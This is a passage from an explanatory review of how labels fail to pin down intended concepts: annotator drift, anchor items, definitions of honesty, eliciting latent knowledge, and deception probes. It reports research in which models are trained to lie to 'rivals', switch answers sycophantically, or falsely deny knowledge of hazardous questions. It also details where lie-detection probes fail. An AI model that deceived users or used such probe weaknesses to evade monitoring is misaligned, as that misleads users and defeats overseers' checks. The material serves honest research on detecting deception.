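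Feedback alone doesn't explain when labels shift. In a second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes, people who began with feedback did not widen the label when it stopped. Lyu and colleagues also cite a study in which fingerprint examiners became more cautious with feedback but did not shift in either direction without it. Albrecht and Spektor point to work in which changing the prevalence of thin bodies shifted young women's judgments of body size but not young men's.

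Most annotators don't find out whether each label was right, so a widening concept is the more likely risk for them. Feedback on a label like "harmful" would have to come from someone who already knows the answer. In the dot experiment, the researchers knew the answer because they had set the boundary themselves, at the middle of the color range.

### Machines in the same position

Albrecht and Spektor tested a small recurrent neural network, a program that processes items in sequence and keeps a short memory of them. They trained it on 500 evenly mixed items, then on 500 in which one category made up only about 10%. On a similarly uneven test, it recognized all the items in the common category but only 61% of those in the rare one, the opposite of what people do without feedback. They conclude that learning from a sequence is not enough to produce the effect seen in people. But the network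 had learned from correct labels, which resemble feedback, and people who get feedback shift in the same direction as the network.

The closest test in language models comes from *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026). The researchers put eight example problems about products before a test problem, and varied how many concerned pleasure rather than practical use. The more examples concerned pleasure, the more readily the models treated the test problem as being about pleasure. Here a common category widened, whereas in Levari's experiments a rare one did. The study isn't a replication of those experiments, because it used few examples and they contained cues to their category.

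A language model that labels each case in a fresh conversation has no memory of earlier cases, so a change in the mix of cases can't shift its standard. Its standard can still change suddenly if the developer replaces the model with a newer version.

### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, looked for drift outside the laboratory. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two unnamed language models and choose one, call a tie, or reject both as bad. The researchers analyzed 1.26 million votes cast from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions had not changed. For the same pair, the share of votes rejecting both answers rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that received many votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3%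 overall.

The increase appeared among repeat voters, at 1.90 points a month, and among newcomers, whose first recorded votes were harsher the later they arrived. This means that individual voters became stricter, as did the wider public that new voters came from. Seeing stronger models in one comparison did not make a voter's next vote harsher, which suggests that expectations changed slowly rather than in reaction to the previous comparison.

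Some of the increase could still come from harder questions. The data don't include the text of the prompts, and the trend on easy English prompts was lower, at 1.30 points a month. The records also identify voters by network address, which several people may share. But the rise appeared in every major language and for nearly every model with enough votes, and changing questions would have to account for that.

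Voters' choices between answers were much steadier. During 2024, rejections of both answers rose by about 14 points, but the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. Developers who train reward models on comparisons are therefore less exposed to this drift than those who ask annotators whether an answer is acceptable.

### Criteria that form during grading

The standards in these studies changed after people began applying them. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found that people may not have a settled standard to begin with. They asked nine professionals who build products with language models to evaluate a model's attempts to list the names mentioned in 100 tweets. Participants chose or wrote criteria, graded outputs as good or bad, and used software that turned the criteria into automatic checks.

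Grading outputs changed participants' criteria, which the researchers call criteria drift. Participants added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing ones. Two people had marked a list as bad if any item was not a proper noun, but after seeing more lists, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. One of the two also said twice that they had given a bad grade only to be consistent with earlier grades, not because they thought the output was bad. Those labels would look reliable in any consistency check, but they no longer recorded what the person wanted.

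The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they discovered those criteria by grading. "I think it's hard to know until you see it", one said. In *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) had described the same problem a decade earlier in people labeling web pages and similar material. They found that tools for refining a concept during labeling made the labels more consistent.

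A guideline fixed before labeling may therefore not match what its author wants afterward. This can happen even with ordinary cases, such as a tweet containing "#Nike", whereas open texture concerns cases that nobody foresaw. Two participants started from the same criterion, that the output should contain no hashtags, but one didn't want the list to include Nike at all, while the other wanted the name without the hashtag symbol. An author can reduce the problem by grading a sample before finishing the guideline, then regrading that sample under the final version.

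The study was small, and most participants worked on an assigned task. People probably have firmer criteria for their own products. The participants who changed "all" to "most" may have realized that they had never needed perfection, or they may have lowered the standard to what the model could do. In the second case, criteria drift makes a poor system look better.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would settle the criteria, because the criteria depended on which outputs participants had seen. Later work on criteria written by language models suggests that settling depends on whether the outputs keep changing. In *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), a model revised its criteria for a single request over as many as fifteen rounds. The criteria's accuracy in predicting preferences mostly leveled off after the early rounds, although the list kept growing. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise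 Comparisons* (2025) instead added criteria while a model was being trained. As the model's answers changed, new faults appeared, and the added criteria included rules against excessive detail and long lists.

### Anchor items

If the share of answers labeled "harmful" falls from 34% to 17%, as in the example of the weekly checks, a developer needs to know how much of the drop comes from the answers and how much from the annotators. The developer can separate the two with anchor items, a fixed set of cases that annotators relabel at intervals, mixed in with new ones. *Who Drifted* (2026) describes a version for automated judges, in which the judge regularly rescores a randomly chosen anchor and the developer compares the score with a human label from before monitoring began. Because the anchors never change, any shift in their scores beyond random variation must come from a change in the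 judge.

Suppose the developer had saved 100 borderline answers from the first week. Annotators flagged 20 of them then and flag 60 now, while their labels for clear cases are the same as before. Applying the old rate of 20% to the new week's answers gives 50 + 40 = 90 harmful answers in 1,000, or 9%. The change then splits into two parts:

17% − 34% = (9% − 34%) + (17% − 9%) = −25 points + 8 points.

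The model's answers improved by 25 points, and the annotators' stricter standard hid eight of them.

Chen and colleagues did something similar with the Arena votes. For each of 18 models, they estimated the monthly change in harshness from pairs without that model, then subtracted that change from the votes on the model's own pairs. The average trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Unchanged models still receive new questions, so fixed answers to fixed prompts would make stricter anchors.

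Relabeling also reveals inconsistency unrelated to drift. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical device in research papers, two annotators each labeled 80 items twice without knowing it. One gave the same label both times to 61 items, and the other to 67. The first annotator changed three items to "annoying" and four away from it, which looks like random variation. The second changed two to "annoying" and none away. That is too few to establish a trend, but this annotator's overall rate of "annoying" labels for recent papers had risen from 5.6% to 10.0% between two batches. A rise of that size would add only three or four "annoying" labels among 80 repeated items, so detecting it reliably would take many more repeated items, or ones chosen from near the boundary.

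How often to relabel depends on the project. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) recommends repeating a small fixed set at the start of each batch. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020) suggests that at least 5% of an annotator's work should be test items with known answers, indistinguishable from the rest. Test items can also serve as anchors, but annotators shouldn't be told the answers, because they might remember them and because feedback can itself shift the standard.

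An anchor set chosen before electric scooters were common can't show how annotators label scooter riders. And if the world has changed, an anchor's original label may now be wrong.

### Following the change or holding to the old standard

Anchors can show that a standard has changed, but not whether a learner should adopt the new one. In one example from Levari and colleagues, a shopper should start to count speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones become scarce, because the aim is to choose the best fruit available. In another, a police officer should not start to count jaywalking as assault when violent crime becomes rare.

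The case for updating labels when a concept changes is clearest when the labels are supposed to reflect current opinion or law. A detector trained to California's definition of a pedestrian should change if the legislature changes that definition. A classifier for hateful language that misses new slurs fails the people it was built to protect. Keeping the old standard also favors the people who wrote the first guideline, because it lets them decide indefinitely for everyone who comes later. And when someone changes their criteria because they understand the task better, their old labels are worse evidence of what they intended.

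The case for keeping a standard fixed is clearest when measuring progress, because a changing standard can hide a model's improvement. On the Arena, the share of votes rejecting both answers was 19.4% in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, although an average model from the later month would be expected to score 78% against one from the earlier month. Keeping the standard fixed also makes sense when the cause of a change doesn't justify it. Annotators who flag more borderline answers only because clear cases have become rare haven't learned anything new about harm. A learner that follows every change in its labels would also follow changes caused by annotators' fatigue or by users coordinating to shift its standard.

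When annotators' labels for the same case change over time, a developer can show them the old and new labels side by side and ask which they now stand by. If they give a reason for the new label that also applies to other cases, the guideline should probably change, and the old examples need new labels. If they can't give such a reason, the earlier standard is the better guide. The answer will sometimes be contested, as with "aggression", and then someone has to decide whose standard the label should follow.

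How much a concept changes also affects whether it needs a new label. *On the Semantics of Concept Drift* adopts a distinction between a concept's core and its margins, and treats a change in the core as replacing the old concept with a different one. Extending "pedestrian" to people on electric scooters changes the margins. If "harmful" came to mean "likely to offend someone", its core would change, and a new label would be clearer than new examples under the old one.

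Developers can sometimes avoid choosing between a fixed standard and the current one by reporting a measure for each, as Chen and colleagues suggest. This requires dated labels and a record of the guideline in force when each label was made. A language model probably can't reconstruct a past standard from its general training. In *ChronoCulture* (2026), researchers had six models predict how people answered questions in two periods. The more people's answers had changed between the periods, the less accurate the models were about both.

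## What examples of honesty teach

Even if annotators agreed perfectly about which answers are honest and never changed their minds, their labels would still fit several concepts. Developers who want to teach a model honesty, or train a probe for dishonesty, usually begin with questions whose answers they know. A model that names Paris as the capital of France gets the label "honest". Its answer is true, the model presumably believes it, it misleads nobody, and it is what the user expected to hear. The label could refer to any of these four qualities, and a training set of easy questions can't separate them.

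### Four things that "honest" can mean

For each pair of these qualities, a case can have one without the other. In the table, "misleading" means trying to give someone a false belief, so a sincere mistake isn't misleading. Most of the cases come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008).

| Qualities | A case that has one without the other |
|---|---|
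| True, believed | George sincerely tells Hillary that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction, but he is wrong |
| True, not misleading | John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week. She answers that he has been ill for two weeks, which is true, but she had a date with him last night |
| Believed, not misleading | An actor in a play says that he is dying. He doesn't believe it, and he isn't trying to fool the audience |
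| True, expected | A user asks a model to play a flat-earther, and it says that the Earth is flat |
| Believed, expected | A model picks answer A to a physics question, then switches to D for a user who claims a doctorate and prefers D |
| Not misleading, expected | A husband tells his wife that a dress he finds ugly looks good on her |

On the traditional definition, a lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes to another person, intending that person to believe it. A lie can therefore turn out to be true. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner lies to his guards by telling them that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, although he thinks the man is elsewhere. The comrade happens to be there, and the guards catch him. Someone who misleads another person by saying something she believes is true doesn't lie on this definition, although some philosophers count any statement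 made in order to deceive as a lie.

Developers have to decide how their guidelines treat such cases. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) applies its honesty rules only to sincere assertions. If a user asks Claude to play a role or write a one-sided essay, false statements in the response don't count as lies. Claude can also explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works. But Anthropic separately forbids deception, which it defines as trying to create false beliefs that people haven't consented to and wouldn't consent to if they understood. Mary's answer would probably break that rule.

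The essay *Model Integrity and Character* quotes the constitution's definition of "truthful": Claude "only sincerely asserts things it believes to be true". The definition refers to the model's beliefs, which an annotator can't check.

Researchers therefore use a substitute, usually the answer a model gives consistently when it has no reason to lie. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) offers some support for this. It infers a model's belief about a case from many of its answers, then tests how much of that belief's predictive power can be recovered by asking the model for a single probability. For the best models, one stated probability recovered over 90%, while weaker models' statements were much less predictive. Capable models therefore often have something stable enough to call a belief, though this doesn't show that they would report it if they had a reason not to.

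### When the labeler can't check

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a model to report what it knows when people can't see the facts. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible series of actions, and the AI carries out a plan whose forecast looks good to people. A complicated plan might let a thief take the diamond while the camera shows a fake image of it. To forecast that image correctly, the predictor must somehow have represented the tampering.

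The developers could add a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They would train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would fit that training:

- The direct translator finds where the predictor's internal state places the diamond and reports that.
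- The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that.

People reach the right answer in every case they can check, so the two reporters give identical answers and have the same loss. The reporters disagree only when the video would fool people, which is when the developers most need an honest answer.

Mistakes in the labels favor the human simulator. Suppose people mislabel 2% of the training cases in a predictable way, because they never notice a glass copy in dim light. The direct translator then matches 98% of the labels, while the human simulator can match all of them. Perfect labels would remove that advantage, but the two would then match the labels equally well.

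The learner's inductive bias then determines which of the two it learns. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible at first sight that training would produce the direct translator, because the predictor has already inferred what is happening. But if the predictor's internal picture of the world is very unlike a person's, translating it may be harder than imitating the person. One proposal for favoring the direct translator was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video looks the same. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a reporter could earn this reward without being honest, by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick among the answers that a person would consider possible.

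Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the problem into theorems. Suppose someone asks about a quantity Y, such as whether the sun shone yesterday. The answer y is truthful if Y = y. It is honest if y is the value that the model considers most probable, given what it has observed. A model that puts the chance of sunshine at 60% is honest if it answers "sunny", even if the day was cloudy. (This is the constitution's "truthful", and neither definition covers Mary's answer.)

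There is a proof that a sufficiently capable model with enough information is truthful exactly when it is honest, so rewarding true answers doesn't have to conflict with honesty. But if the people or programs judging the answers make mistakes that a model can learn to predict, every model that earns the maximum reward simulates the judge. Training may still produce a model that simulates the judge even if the judge makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. For example, an engineer might correctly label a thousand short programs as working or broken but miss a subtle bug in a later one. The thousand labels fit both "works" and "looks to the engineer as if it works".

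The last theorem assumes a training method that does not favor one model over another that is equally capable, but every real method does. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee based on behavior alone, but it gives no reason to think that simulators are likely. The proof also assumes that the model and its users divide the world into the same variables. Without that assumption, it would be unclear what counts as an honest answer to some questions.

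### An ally, a rival and a secret bit

Researchers can create such a tie on purpose and then check which concept a probe learned. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) does this with a simple game. The prompt states that an access flag is set to 0 or 1. The user then claims to be the model's ally or its rival and asks for the value. In training, the model earned 1 point for a true answer to an ally and 1.5 for a false answer to a rival, and it lost points for a false answer to an ally or a true answer to a rival. It answered in a code that changed on every trial, such as L for 0 and K for 1, so that a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting which letter the model was about to output.

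| User | True bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Researchers often train truth probes on cases where the model behaves as it should, which here means the ally trials. In those trials the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same, so a probe trained to detect one is exactly the same as a probe trained to detect the other. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

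On rival trials, the two readings of the probe make opposite predictions. Take two rival trials with different bits. A truth probe ranks them correctly if the one with true bit 1 scores higher, and a probe for the prescribed answer does so if the one with prescribed answer 1 scores higher. But on rival trials, prescribed answer 1 means true bit 0. Every pair of trials that counts as a success on one reading counts as a failure on the other, and ties count as half on both, so

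AUROC(true bit) + AUROC(prescribed answer) = 1.

In the main experiment, a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 learned to answer falsely on every rival trial. A probe fitted to the ally trials scored 0.006 for the true bit on new rival trials, averaged over three training runs. The prescribed answer on rival trials is the opposite of the true bit, so the same probe scored 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe fitted to both ally and rival trials, with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 in every run.

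The 1.000 shows that the true bit could still be read from the activations, so it would be wrong to conclude from the 0.006 alone that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it. A probe couldn't reach 1.000 using only a weighted sum of the prescribed answer P and the user's role R (0 for an ally, 1 for a rival). The true bit is 1 when exactly one of P and R is 1, so the sum aP + bR would have to exceed some threshold c in both of those cases, which means a > c and b > c. It would also have to stay below c when P and R are both 0, so c > 0, and when both are 1, so a + b < c. But if a and b each exceed a positive c, their sum can't be less than c. The activations must therefore contain something else related to the truth.

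The same comparison in other models gave less uniform results for the probes fitted to ally trials.

| Model | False answers to rivals | Fitted to ally trials | Fitted to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 9 billion parameters | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Llama, 8 billion, other training settings | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
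| Mistral, 7 billion | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The models in the last two rows had learned to give rivals the same answer every time, which was false about half the time. Their ally-trained probes mostly tracked the true bit, even though the labels left the question as open as in the other rows. In another test, Jayabahu gave one Llama model various instructions to deceive rivals. Under one of these instructions, two probes classified new ally trials perfectly. On the same rival trials, the probe fitted to that instruction's own ally trials scored 0.080, while the probe fitted under a different instruction scored 0.986.

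The experiment has important limits. The bit appears in the prompt, so the successful probe may be reading a copy of the prompt that the model has retained rather than a belief. That probe also had about 700 training examples, against about 350 for the ally-only probe, and Jayabahu didn't compare probes with equal amounts of data. Still, doubling the number of ally trials would have left the two labels identical. In a harder version, the model had to infer the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. A probe fitted to both kinds of trial still reached 1.000 in Gemma's deeper layers, which is evidence against simple copying, but no model lied to rivals reliably in that version.

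A model may not use the information that a probe can read from its activations. Pushing Gemma's activations along the successful probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful. The method also needs labeled examples of the model lying, which developers won't have for a model that nobody has caught lying.

### From one kind of lie to another

Most developers want a probe that also works on lies unlike those in its training set. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether probes can do this in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), using Llama 3.3, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model. They collected true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts within fiction (Frodo carried the One Ring) and ethics. They also added two kinds of lie that separate truth from what the user expects.

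For sycophantic lies, they first asked the model science questions with no other context. They then repeated each question, this time from a user who claimed relevant expertise and preferred a particular answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they labeled the response a lie. In the matching honest example, the user preferred the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so agreement alone can't distinguish the lie from the honest answer.

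In the other kind, which they call expectation-inverted, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. True and false statements followed. Because the user now expected falsehoods, the researchers labeled the true statements as lies.

Probes scored above 0.95 on new examples of the kind they were trained on. Those trained on one of the five ordinary kinds also worked well on the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements. A single probe trained on all the kinds did about as well on each as the best specialized probe.

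The expectation-inverted result depends partly on how lying is defined. Few people would say that someone who tells the truth when asked to lie has lied, and it isn't a lie under the traditional definition either. Under the researchers' labels, a perfect detector of literal truth would score 0, and a perfect detector of met expectations would score 1. A score near 0.55 therefore suggests that the probes didn't consistently track either one. The 0.28 looks like the score of a truth probe with its sign reversed, and flipping the sign would give 0.72.

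The sycophancy result is more worrying, because there the model did abandon its own answer. Part of the cause seems to be the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Before that training, probes for ordinary truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in both the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Afterward, they scored 0.59 and 0.62, respectively.

In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) studied lies that no annotator could identify from the wording. They used Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers from four open models. In its hardest part, a model says it doesn't know the answer to a hazardous question, although other tests have shown that it does. Llama gave exactly the same reply, "I do not know the answer," in 78 lies and 112 honest answers. The benchmark's standard probe scored 0.12 on this part. Directions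 that the researchers derived from honest and deceptive role-play mostly tracked the words of a denial, and when the words were identical, they did no better on Llama than random directions could.

The group then looked for a signal of knowledge instead of deceit. They took 60 questions that a large model can answer and 60 that nobody can, such as unrecorded details about real places, and inserted the same denial after each. They used the average difference in activations between the two sets as a direction for "knows the answer". This direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials in two of the four models, narrowly in a third, and not in the fourth. Some of this success may come from the type of question, since a classifier given only the questions could tell the two sets apart 95% of the time.

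### Probes for particular kinds of deception

If no general probe works everywhere, developers could train one for each kind of deception that worries them. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) tries this with instruction pairs, a common design that puts the same true sentence after two prompts, one telling the model to pretend to be honest and the other to pretend to be deceptive. The probe learns to tell from the model's activations on the sentence which prompt came before it. Because the sentence is the same in both cases, the probe can't be learning whether it is true. Across 2,000 probes trained this way, the choice of prompts explained about 71% of the variation in performance, while the choice of facts explained 2.5%.

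They then wrote prompts for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffing, evasion and concealment, and tested the probes on ten datasets.

| Probe | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Standard honest and deceptive prompts | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
| Best specialized probe for each dataset, chosen after seeing the results | 0.797 |

The last figure is too optimistic as a forecast, because choosing the best probe after seeing the results benefits from luck. But the choice wasn't all luck. The specialized probe that did best on half of a dataset was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. A fairer test used artificial datasets in which the researchers knew the kind of deception in advance. The probe made for that kind ranked in the top three for 8 of the 16 kinds, compared with about three expected by chance. Specialization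 therefore helps, but a probe's name isn't a reliable guide to what it detects.

Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the standard probe may react when a model tells the truth in a role that calls for a lie. In one example, a model played a Boeing spokesperson with instructions to protect the company's reputation. An airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes, and the model answered truthfully. The standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive, while a probe trained with prompts about outright lies correctly classified it as honest. Jayabahu found another reason to doubt what such probes measure, because the probes could still distinguish the two instructions when the model's inserted reply stated no value and so could not be a lie.

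### Role-play

The hardest cases for these probes are when the model says false things because someone has given it a character. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts for 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from George Orwell's *1984*. Each character got about 100 yes-or-no questions on which its beliefs conflict with the facts. Three models answered every question once in character and once as a normal assistant, for 8,916 responses in total.

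Most of the eight earlier probes the group tested did reasonably well on these responses. But all the false answers came after a character prompt and all the true ones after an assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the prompt. The group therefore put both the true and the false answers after the character prompt. In a further test, the correct answer broke an instruction. The instruction was to give the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe had to rank "(13)" as more truthful than "[11]". The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3.

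| What the probe trained on | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Correct answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Facts under honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| The group's own training set | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

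The first four probes had learned something close to "does what the prompt asks", because the true answer in their training sets was usually also the obedient one. The group's own training set included questions with an instruction to answer wrongly, and labeled both possible answers by whether they were correct. The group designed this set to separate truth from obedience, so the resulting probe's perfect score in the last column is unsurprising. The 0.976 is better evidence, because the training statements covered only city locations, Spanish translations and chemical symbols. There are probably other confounders. In Gemma 4, a newer model, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the instruction test and two similar ones but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character prompt.

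These results depend on calling the flat-earther's answers lies. von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model would consistently say as a normal assistant, whatever character it is playing. They reason that a user who reads a falsehood faces the same risk whether or not the model was in character. Under Anthropic's constitution, a model that plays a flat-earther at the user's request isn't lying. Natarajan's group similarly counted it as an error when the standard probe flagged harmless fiction. The two groups would label some of the same sentences differently, so no detector can satisfy both, even with more data. The developer has to decide whether to detect false content or deceit.

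### One notion of truth or several

Some researchers think that language models have a single general representation of truth, and that probes fail to transfer only because their training sets were too narrow. Others think that models have several distinct ones. Ying and colleagues propose that both are right. According to their truthfulness spectrum hypothesis, a model's activations contain some directions that track truth in every domain, some in a few, and some in only one.

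The case for a general notion rests on how far some probes transfer. If the model represented truth separately for each topic, a probe trained on cities and chemical symbols probably wouldn't work on a medieval physician's beliefs. Al Zami and colleagues also tested probes on kinds of lie left out of the training data. A probe trained on all the other datasets averaged about 0.92 when the denials of knowledge were excluded.

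The success of Ying's combined probe is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers tested it mostly on new examples of the kinds it was trained on. A probe for Llama 3.3 has 8,192 weights, enough to add several separate signals together. This probe also can't have learned literal truth, because it had to rank true statements above false ones in most of the data and below them in the expectation-inverted part.

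Ying's group also has direct evidence for narrower notions. After removing the shared directions from the activations, they still found directions that predicted truth in one domain and were close to useless in the others. They then pushed a smaller Llama model's activations along different directions while it answered factual questions. Most of the single-domain directions slightly increased its preference for correct over wrong answers, while the general direction slightly reduced it. The group suggests that the general direction may be a blend that a probe can find but the model doesn't use. The effects were small, and all the questions were factual, which favored directions learned from facts.

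On balance, the evidence supports a fairly general signal for whether a plain statement is correct, alongside separate signals for obeying an instruction, agreeing with the user and knowing an answer. That would explain why probes transfer well between geography and chemistry but badly from factual statements to flattery. It would also mean that some of the dispute is about which statements to label as lies, since researchers who label them differently train their probes to combine these signals differently.

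## How to measure the gap

In the game with allies and rivals, Jayabahu could work out what each probe had learned because the rules fixed the right answer on every trial. Developers have no such rules for "pedestrian", "harmful" or "honest". They can ask people to judge particular cases, but the intended concept also covers cases nobody has thought of and leaves some borderline cases undecided. So no single number can express how far a learned concept is from the intended one.

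Fairness researchers have the same difficulty. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) summarizes Jacobs and Wallach's argument that nobody can observe fairness directly, so researchers measure a stand-in and have to check that it is reliable and valid. The measures below are also stand-ins, and each tests only part of the chain from intention to behavior.

| Measure | What it compares | Part of the chain it tests |
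|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity score for a policy | Readers' verdicts on what the policy permits | Guideline to labels, before labeling starts |
| Kappa or alpha | Different annotators' labels | Guideline to labels |
| Held-out accuracy | A model's answers and the labels, on familiar cases | Labels to learned concept |
| Retraining and rival solutions | Several models' answers on new cases | Labels to learned concept |
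| Contrast sets | A model's answers and people's judgments on edited cases | The whole chain, at a few chosen points |

No measure in the table checks the guideline separately against the intended concept. To do that, someone has to ask the people who commissioned the training to judge cases, then compare their answers with what the guideline requires.

### Why held-out accuracy misses it

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, treat a held-out test as support for a promise about a model's average performance on future data from the same source, but not on other data.

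Suppose two pedestrian detectors each match 97% of the labels on 10,000 test images. Each is wrong on 300 images, so they can disagree on at most 600. On images from another source, they could disagree on every one. A bigger test set from the same source would reduce the sampling error of that 97%, from about 0.17 percentage points with 10,000 images to 0.017 with a million, but it would still only measure agreement with the labels on familiar images.

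Held-out accuracy can even be higher for a network that has learned the wrong concept. D'Amour et al. cite a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink showed which lesions a doctor found suspicious, and the doctor may have used information missing from the photograph. If so, a network that ignored the ink would score lower on held-out photographs, although it would be more useful to a doctor who hadn't yet made a diagnosis.

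Sometimes several models score equally well, and chance determines which one the developer gets. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many models that perform equally well on held-out data. Unlike underdetermination, which depends only on the examples, underspecification also depends on the learner, so developers can test for it by training the model again.

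### Retraining with a different random seed

Training usually starts from random parameter values and goes through the examples in random order, both determined by a number called the random seed. D'Amour's group trained the same kind of model repeatedly, changing little more than the seed, and confirmed that held-out accuracy barely changed. They then ran every copy on the same stress tests, sets of inputs chosen to check behavior that the ordinary test doesn't cover.

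In one case, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the photo collection ImageNet. The stress tests included test photos altered as strongly as the benchmark allowed and ObjectNet, a set of photos of familiar objects in unusual settings.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
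| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |

If the accuracies follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 copies would typically be about half a point apart on ordinary images and 11 points apart on pixelated ones. The 56-point drop in average accuracy on pixelated images is a weakness all the copies share, while the spread around that average reflects what the training did not determine. Held-out accuracy would not have helped a developer pick the best copy, because the group found no clear correlation between it and accuracy on the altered images.

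Copies with similar accuracies can also behave differently. On ObjectNet, the copies' accuracies were nearly identical, but two copies disagreed on 51% of the photos on average. Much of this disagreement may be guesswork, since the copies were usually wrong. However, the small differences in accuracy were larger than they would have been if the errors had fallen randomly among the copies.

The group repeated the experiment with a larger model that had first been trained on a much bigger image collection. The spread fell to 0.8 points on pixelated images but rose to 1.9 on images with changed contrast. The copies of this model also shared their early training and differed only in the final stage, so training them separately from the start might have produced a wider spread.

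Pixelation mostly tests how well a model handles poor images. Another of the group's experiments comes closer to testing which concept a model learned. They trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to rate how similar two sentences are in meaning. On the held-out test, every version's ratings correlated with people's ratings at between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then checked whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between this preference and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. All the versions picked up gender stereotypes to some extent, but how strongly depended on the seed.

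### Two rules for brackets

Nobody can list all the concepts that fit a set of photographs. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) used an artificial task with two known rules for classifying strings of brackets. Every positive example had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, like (()), while every negative example had neither property. The labels therefore fit a counting rule and a nesting rule equally well.

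The group trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. All reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings. The group then tested the models on 1,000 strings such as ))((, which have equal numbers of each bracket but are badly nested.

Sixty-six networks accepted all 1,000 strings, as the counting rule requires. Twenty-eight rejected at least 900, which is close to what the nesting rule requires. Another 18 accepted a string if it began with an opening bracket. These 18 can't have used that rule on strings like those in training, because it would have mislabeled about half of the negative examples. They therefore switched rules on new kinds of strings, which no held-out test could have revealed.

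The networks also differed in depth and training settings, which had large effects. For example, no single-layer network learned the nesting rule. But even with identical settings, changing the seed shifted the share of rejected strings by more than 90 percentage points in the most extreme case.

Li's group could partly predict which rule a network had learned without testing it on the new strings. In some networks with two or three layers, the internal activations on familiar strings tracked which positions broke the nesting rule. Of the networks with this pattern, 96% rejected most of the badly nested strings, but about a third of the networks that rejected most of them lacked the pattern. To confirm that the pattern was predictive, the researchers needed many networks whose behavior on the new strings they already knew. Developers of a large model rarely have such a set of networks.

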